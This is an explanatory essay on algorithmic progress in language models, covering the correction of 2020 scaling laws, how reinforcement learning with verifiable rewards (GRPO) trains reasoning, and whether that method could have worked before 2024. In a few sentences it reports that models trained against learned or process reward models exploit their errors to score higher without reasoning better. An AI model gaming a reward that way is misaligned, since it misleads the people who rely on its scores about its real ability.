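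A difference of a few hundredths in loss had a large effect on test scores. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Only part of the improvement came from the new split. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (AdamW in place of Adam) and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues found in smaller experiments that these changes lowered the loss too. At full scale, they had only this one pair of runs to compare.

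### How the error arose

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, closely replicated the 2020 experiments and then fixed one problem at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 with an adjustment meant to correct for their batch size. The replication gave 0.84 on one of two web-text datasets, and the fixes lowered it to 0.50. Results on the other dataset were similar.

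| Experiment | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Counting the work of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The first problem was how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and its final layer needs a similar table to turn the result into a probability for each possible next token. They left these tables out of N because the trends looked cleaner without them, and they also left the final layer out of the compute. This makes almost no difference in a very large model, but in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, the final layer accounted for roughly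 90% of the compute.

Pearce and Song show mathematically why this raises the exponent. They approximate the total number of parameters as N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes the embeddings. N therefore misses about half of the total when it is 10 million, but less than 5% when it is a billion. In models so small that the embeddings dominate, the total grows only as the cube root of N, so the term A/N^α behaves as if its exponent were α/3. Replacing α with α/3 in β/(α+β) raises the result from 0.51 to 0.76. When Pearce and Song simulated the whole range of sizes from 2020 with Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, they got 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones.

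Training begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens in total, so its best stopping point would come before the warmup ended. Small models needed extra text to get past the warmup, which made their optimal amount of text look too large and made that amount appear to grow too slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters.

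The batch size had a similar effect. Every step used about half a million tokens, so a small model trained on the right amount of text got only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this problem and tried to fix it by adjusting 0.88 to 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning rate schedule used in the 2020 experiments. It was designed for 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended with the rate still high and a worse loss than they could have had. Porian and colleagues found that fixing this barely changed the exponent, and they reached 0.50 without any learning rate decay. Pearce and Song found the same in much smaller models. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind therefore recommended the right balance of model size and data, although their explanation for the earlier error was mostly wrong.

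The error therefore came from measurement, not from a conceptual mistake. Kaplan and colleagues knew that N and D had to be traded off against each other. They got the wrong exponent because they measured it in small models, where shortcuts that are harmless in large models distort the results, and then extended the trend to models hundreds of times larger. All three problems fade as models grow, so Hoffmann and colleagues could get the right answer without identifying them, because most of their models had over 500 million parameters.

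Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed in their 2020 paper that their recipe added text too slowly to be consistent with their own measurements of how loss depends on the amount of text. They calculated that their laws must break down by about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that this might be the point where a model has learned everything reliable that text can teach it. Their list of caveats also included the possibility that they had failed to tune some setting that affects scaling.

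### What an earlier correction would have cost

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the correction took years partly because the experiments needed to find it were very expensive. The 2022 experiments were large, but even the biggest of the nine fixed budgets was less than a hundredth of Gopher's compute, and Porian and colleagues showed that much less compute would have been enough.

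They got the right exponent with models of at most 901 million parameters, roughly the scale of the 2020 experiments. One set of training runs took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP and the search for good settings took 2.04 × 10^20, together about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2020. Pearce and Song used five much smaller models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

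These later researchers already knew what answer to look for. In 2020, someone who got 0.49 from five tiny models would have had little reason to trust it over 0.73 from a much larger study. But it would have been reasonable to repeat the larger study more carefully before spending a thousand times as much on one model.

### How much the correction was worth

The gain from the correction depends on the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best size is

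N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C_min/8.64 × 10^19)^0.73,

where C_min is the compute a run would need with very small batches. At the batch size they recommended, a run needs twice as much, so C_min is half the actual budget. At 10^20 FLOP the formula gives 0.87 billion parameters, and the corrected constants give 0.85 billion, so the two recipes nearly coincide. At 10^21 FLOP they give 4.7 and 2.8 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of each size at that budget, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

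The new recipe's benefit is scale-dependent. With the corrected constants, its compute-equivalent gain is only 1.1 at 10^21 FLOP, but it rises to 1.5 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 3.3 at Gopher's budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of a typical 2023 budget, as part of a fuller accounting of gains. This figure comes from using the published constants and treating C_min as the whole budget. The same calculation gives 1.5 with the corrected constants and the factor of two, so 3.7 is probably too high.

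Gundlach and colleagues also warn that it is unclear which recipe many developers followed. According to Porian and colleagues, the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The table applies both recipes to the five large models that Hoffmann and colleagues list. The last column divides the compute each model used by the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split. These factors are rough because the calculation applies constants from DeepMind's training data to other companies' models.

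| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Best size by 2020 formula (billions) | Best size by corrected constants (billions) | Excess compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 300 | 312 | 53 | 1.6× |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | 178 | 300 | 316 | 53 | 1.7× |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 | 300 | 440 | 67 | 2.0× |
| LaMDA (2022) | 137 | 168 | 171 | 35 | 1.9× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 | 270 | 650 | 89 | 2.9× |

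All five models were smaller than the 2020 formula prescribed but still three to six times too large. Training them took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and less than half of that would have given the same losses with the right balance of model size and training data.

Byrnes's other explanation for the delay is that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that people found it soon after that. The small gain at 10^21 FLOP supports the first part. The expected difference in loss there is below 0.01, and Kaplan and colleagues reported that chance moved their losses by about 0.02. Anyone comparing the recipes with one small run of each could easily have missed the benefit.

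The second half is less convincing. GPT-3, released in the same year as the 2020 recipe, was already well into the range where the mistake wasted significant compute. For almost two more years, several well-funded teams used about twice the compute they needed, although they could have found the problem with an experiment using a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. By the definitions used here, this is a short case of neglect.

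The correction is modest evidence for an overhang. A crowded field overlooked a factor of two or three in something it knew to be important, which somewhat weakens the view that such fields quickly approach maximum efficiency. But the field found the error within about two years, and nobody can gain much more by refining the balance. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute.

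Developers have since deliberately trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward.

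## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

The corrected balance of model size and training text made base models better at predicting text. The large jump in mathematics and programming at the end of 2024 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later stage of training in which a model writes out solutions to problems and learns from whether its answers are right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert calls its core idea "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". Lambert helped coin the name in 2024, but researchers had been marking language models' answers automatically since at least 2021.

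### One training step

Suppose the problem is to add up all the prime numbers below 20, which makes 77. One step of training goes like this:

1. The model writes several separate solutions. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A short program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on test cases.
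3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the best-known method for the last two steps, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Most of them worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. If G attempts at a problem earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

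A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even tokens in a mistaken step of a solution that reached the right answer. Nobody has to grade the individual steps, because over many attempts the useful ones appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

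To limit the size of each update, GRPO looks at the ratio ρ between an attempt's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good attempt's probability has risen by 20%. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

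GRPO is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general method from 2017, that needs less computation. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written solution. That is hard when the solution may later correct itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two methods on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes another team's finding that plain PPO with a right-or-wrong reward was enough. So GRPO made training easier, but it was not indispensable.

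### Why the starting success rate matters

If the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the formula gives 0/0. The training method in *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero, and the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves such groups out, so the model learns nothing from them in either case.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group has something to teach with probability

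1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Useful groups with 16 attempts | Useful groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56.0% | 96.2% |

DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 32 problems per step, with a group of 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 20%, about 31 of the 32 groups would be useful. At 0.1%, there would be about one useful group every two steps. More attempts can make up for a weak model, but at a success rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. The same algorithm can therefore look worthless on one base model and work well on a slightly better one.

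A 20% average success rate doesn't guarantee any useful groups, because the model might always solve a fifth of the problems and never solve the rest. A good training set needs problems that the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves.

### Attempts from 2021 to early 2024

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, training them further on written solutions. Each model then generated 100 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They used these marked solutions to train a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. For a new problem, the first model generated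 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. When the smaller model generated more than about 400 solutions per problem, its accuracy began to fall, which the researchers attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

They therefore had about 750,000 marked attempts from each model, and the smaller model already solved about a fifth of the test problems. The training step described above uses this kind of data, but they used it only to train the verifier, not the model that wrote the solutions.

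In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on explanations it wrote itself. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, wrote a short explanation and an answer for each problem. The researchers kept the explanations that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the trained model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. That was 12.5 percentage points better than the same model trained to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

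"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" shows that its training procedure approximates a policy gradient, the standard way to raise expected reward by adjusting probabilities. Right attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the model never learns what to avoid, and it learns nothing from problems it cannot solve. To let it learn from those problems, the researchers gave the model the right answer to each one it had failed, asked it for an explanation, and trained it on that explanation as if there had been no hint.

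The arithmetic experiment in STaR shows that training can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. Hints and a mixture of easy and hard sums presumably helped it start learning. STaR used a smaller base model and shorter explanations than the models of 2024 and, unlike them, got no training signal from failed attempts.

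In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that checking only final answers (outcome feedback) was an efficient way to get more of them right, while feedback on individual steps helped make the reasoning correct. They recommended outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete check exists, and DeepSeek later used it for mathematics.

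In the meantime, step-level checking seemed more promising to many researchers. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) was the first paper to demonstrate that checking each step separately improves mathematical reasoning. They used labels from human experts to train a process reward model, which scores every step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labelling as costly and hard to scale, and Shao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels were wrong. Later researchers labelled steps automatically by having a model continue from each one many times and counting how often it reached the right answer.

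*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a process reward model can also exploit the reward model's systematic errors and score higher without reasoning better. Compared with o1 and R1, this line of work lacked a simple reward. But researchers still had evidence for it as late as February 2024, when Shao and colleagues found that step-level rewards beat outcome rewards in experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

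Most of the modern method had been published by early 2024. *ReFT* (2024) combined a warm-up on written solutions with PPO on the same questions, rewarding correct answers. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on three sets of mathematics problems with two base models. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla et al., 2024) compared PPO with expert iteration, which resembles STaR but here used 96 attempts per question, and with training a model to produce attempts of a requested quality. The idea was evidently familiar enough by then that researchers were comparing versions of it.

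Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. After this training, the majority answer across many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had mainly made the model more reliable at giving correct answers it could already find.

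In Lambert's view, such work generally differed from the later reasoning models in that researchers had scaled their methods far less, or their training had sacrificed some of the model's general ability to improve its mathematics or programming.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its size or training recipe. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as the first models to use RLVR successfully. The December version of o1 solved 79.2% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 without such training, solved 9.3%.

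DeepSeek published its method, so readers can compare it directly with the company's work from a year earlier. R1-Zero was the experimental model that learned by reinforcement learning alone.

| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
| Starting point | Model fine-tuned on worked solutions | Base model |
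| Attempts per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Longest attempt allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Reward | Learned reward model | Fixed rules for the answer and its format |
| Penalty for drift (β) | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 attempts brought it to 86.7%. Its solutions grew longer throughout training, although no rule rewarded length. The model learned to go back over its work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on solution length at step 8,200.

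R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These changes mostly helped R1 follow instructions and answer general questions. Its AIME score of 79.8% was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's.

DeepSeek's researchers also describe what failed. They gave up on process reward models because reasoning steps are hard to define and judge, and because the model being trained learns to exploit a learned reward model. Tree search, which had worked for Go, failed because a text has too many possible continuations. Early runs with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, but a later run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did.

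R1-Zero also started from a base model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. The web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

### What was new and what was old

The algorithm was the oldest part of the method. PPO was seven years old when o1 appeared. GRPO dates only from 2024, but PPO could have worked in its place. Researchers were already grading attempts by their final answers in 2021 and training models on the successful ones in 2022.

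R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, only seven times as many as each of Cobbe and colleagues' models had produced in 2021. The length of the attempts grew much more. A solution to a grade-school problem takes a few lines, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens, enough to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Lambert calls models that can handle such long texts a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. At least part of the delay therefore came from the lack of such models.

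The other novelty was that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without step labels, a learned reward model or human solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning began. Leaving these out required no new idea, but it worked only with a base model that already solved some of the problems.

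## Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning could have worked before 2024

By 2022, researchers had the training algorithm, the automatic checker and the idea of learning from successful attempts, but the large gains came only at the end of 2024. Whether that delay was neglect depends on whether DeepSeek's 2025 recipe would have produced a large gain with the models of 2020, 2022 or 2023.

Narrow gains were certainly possible before 2024, since OpenAI's verifier produced one in 2021 and STaR produced another in 2022. It is less clear whether anyone could have achieved the broad jump in mathematics, science and programming from GPT-4o to o1.

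### The cost on older models

Compute would not have stopped a well-funded lab. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Suppose GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, had made as many attempts as R1-Zero, about 5.3 million, at 2,000 tokens each. That would have taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 5% of the compute OpenAI originally used to train GPT-3. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, so the bill would have been higher than the FLOP count suggests, but a company that could afford to train GPT-3 could probably have paid it.

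Context length was a bigger obstacle. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens, including the question. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a limit of 8,192, or 32,768 in a more expensive version. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero at least 32,768 for each attempt. The long reasoning that was a main part of the 2025 method would therefore have been impossible in 2020, but much less restricted in 2023.

### How much the training added to GPT-4o

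In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which let outsiders compare models whose base models were equally good. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, lists approximate losses beside scores on AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses. The original index, from Epoch AI, combines more than 40 benchmarks into one scale.

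| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's own index puts GPT-4o at 128 and o3 at 147, a gap of 19 points. Models without reasoning training have been gaining about 6 points a year on that index, so 19 points is about three years of their progress. GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o with a clearly lower loss, improved on GPT-4o's score by less than half as much as o3 did.

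In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as reasoning training. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

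That factor of 10 combines the effect of training with the effect of thinking for longer. Epoch AI separated the two for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. If the two multiply to 10, each is worth roughly a factor of 3. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. The estimate of 10 depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from, and it could be too low because it leaves out other algorithmic progress. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain.

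All of this evidence is about the effect of the training on models from 2024 and 2025. How well it applies to 2023 depends on whether GPT-4's base model was as good a starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If loss is a good guide to how ready a model is for reasoning training, the training could have worked about as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-4o, and o1 could have been released as much as eighteen months earlier.

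The comparison is weakest at the point this argument depends on. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not correct for that. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and a model can predict code well without being good at checking its own mathematics.

### What a base model must already do

Two base models of the same size and age can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama.

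They traced the difference to four habits:

- checking one's own work
- abandoning an approach that fails
- setting intermediate goals
- reasoning backward from the target

Qwen showed these habits before reinforcement learning began, and Llama mostly did not. When the researchers first trained Llama on text selected for the habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. This experiment is much better evidence that the habits matter than the original comparison, because the two models differ in many other ways. Checking and backtracking mattered most on Countdown, but Gandhi and colleagues leave open which habits matter for programming or creative writing.

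Alibaba and Meta released these two models within a week of each other in September 2024, the same month OpenAI previewed o1. So even then a base model could lack the prerequisite, and a lab that tested the recipe on Llama would have had reason to drop it. DeepSeek's early runs with small models were also discouraging.

The missing prerequisite was therefore partly text that shows how a problem was worked out. People have always published worked solutions, but these rarely record the dead ends. Language models' answers often show every step, but they were scarce on the web before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. DeepSeek acknowledges that its training data contained many such answers. It is plausible that base models became easier to train with reinforcement learning after 2022 simply because the web contained more of them.

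Training text improved a great deal over these years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of year-by-year public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer designs gave 3.7. But they scored the models on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and the newer datasets also benefited from broader collection and better filtering. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from worked reasoning, let alone from AI-written text.

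Even if such text was necessary, laboratories did not have to wait for it to appear on the web. Gandhi and colleagues got the effect by choosing the text they trained Llama on. A laboratory in 2022 could have paid people to write down their false starts, and one with GPT-4 could have generated the text. Either laboratory would first have had to know that the model lacked this.

### New abilities or better aim

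How far an old model could have improved also depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. With a large k, this measure can include problems that the model solves only rarely.

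A base model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time. If training raises the rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other, the average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, and the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion) to versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems on one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,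 while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concludes that the training sharpens abilities the base model already has. The six algorithms it tested performed similarly. With each, the share of problems the trained model solved in a single attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training a small model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve, but in 2022 there was no stronger reasoning model to imitate.

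Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that base models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and inspected some of the doubtful cases themselves.

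By this stricter measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was smaller on two easier problem sets, and there was none on Minerva, possibly because the reinforcement learning used only math problems with whole-number answers.

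Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it got right and found sound reasoning in five of the six clear cases. The sample was small and came from the 2024 contest. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues found lasting gains in programming, but with a model that had already been trained to imitate R1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports the view that training can go beyond the base model if the problems come in a suitable order.

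The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. A simplified version of Wen and colleagues' theory shows why the base model matters on their view too. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and b the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is qa + (1 − q)b, and a sound attempt can expect to beat it by

(1 − q)(a − b).

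Rewarding only correct answers favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the correct answer. But the share of rewards that goes to sound reasoning also depends on how often the model produces it. Suppose sound attempts reach the correct answer 90% of the time and unsound attempts 5% of the time. If a tenth of the attempts are sound, they receive two thirds of the rewards. If only one in a thousand is sound, they receive under 2%, and nearly all the rewards go to unsound attempts that reached the correct answer by luck.

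For older models, then, repeated sampling is a useful forecast of what reinforcement learning could have achieved. OpenAI's verifier worked in 2021 because GPT-3 often produced at least one correct solution in 100 attempts at a grade-school problem. Reinforcement learning could have trained it to solve some of those problems on the first attempt. It could not have done the same for contest problems that GPT-3 almost never solved by sound reasoning, whether or not reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has.

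### One speed-up at each company

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the shift to reasoning models, although OpenAI did not release the first of them until September. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's models had sped up at that point. Anthropic's models kept their old pace until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast.

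The simplest explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, according to nostalgebraist, is that the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. Many people instead attribute it to coding agents, AI systems that now do much of the programming in AI research. But nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If agents had added a second doubling to the first, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has doubled its pace only once.

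The evidence on coding agents is mixed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the company's earlier trend, to human research. Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check this. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of coding tools in 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher hardly grew. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a jump at Mythos alone does not fit Anthropic's scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) accepted this, re-plotted the scores and found that they match a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. dprkay suspects that the faster pace came from Anthropic using the model internally.

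nostalgebraist's account also has to deal with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It came out in February 2025 with extended thinking, and according to oaoage it scored 140, against 133 for its predecessor at nearly the same loss. Anthropic was therefore already getting something from reasoning training months before its pace changed. The account survives if what arrived in late 2025 was the scale of the training and not the technique. The two explanations also make different predictions: a technique that arrives once should leave progress steady at the new rate, while ever better agents should keep raising it. About a year of noisy scores is too little to tell.

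Reasoning training kept improving after the first models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall. An earlier laboratory given the early 2025 recipe would therefore have had an immature version of the method.

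### Which years look feasible

As of December 2026, the evidence supports different answers for different years.

| Year | Typical limit on length | Likely result of the 2025 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,048 tokens | Better results on short, easy problems |
| 2022 | About 4,000 tokens | Solid gains in school mathematics and simple programming, but probably no broad jump |
| 2023 | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 for some models | A large gain for the few companies with a base model like GPT-4 |

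The conclusion about 2020 is fairly certain. The conclusion about 2023 is probably correct, but it depends mostly on whether GPT-4 had the reasoning habits found in Qwen but not in Llama.

A working recipe still takes time to scale up. DeepSeek took eleven months to get from DeepSeekMath to R1, and Anthropic took about a year after o1, if nostalgebraist is right. A company given the recipe when GPT-4 came out might therefore have had a reasoning model around March 2024, six months before o1. OpenAI had GPT-4 before the public did, so it could have started sooner. On these figures, the broad jump could have come months earlier than it did. The narrow gains were neglected for longer, since researchers had demonstrated them by 2022 and few people followed up.

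The closest experiment described so far is STaR, which lacked important parts of the 2025 recipe. A direct test would run the full recipe on GPT-J and the original GPT-4 base model, after extending their context windows. Only OpenAI could run the GPT-4 test. Anyone with a moderate budget could test the role of AI-written text by training two base models to the same loss, one on web pages collected before November 2022 and the other on pages from 2024. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning. If the model trained on older pages did nearly as well, that would show that newer web text was not a prerequisite, and it would considerably strengthen the case that researchers neglected the approach before 2023.

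## DeepSeek and other sudden falls in the cost of AI

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in December 2024, less than four weeks before R1. The company said V3 cost $5.6 million to train, and many people compared this with the billions of dollars American companies were spending. In late January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. The episode looks like evidence of an overhang, because a small company seemed to have found savings that had been available to everyone.

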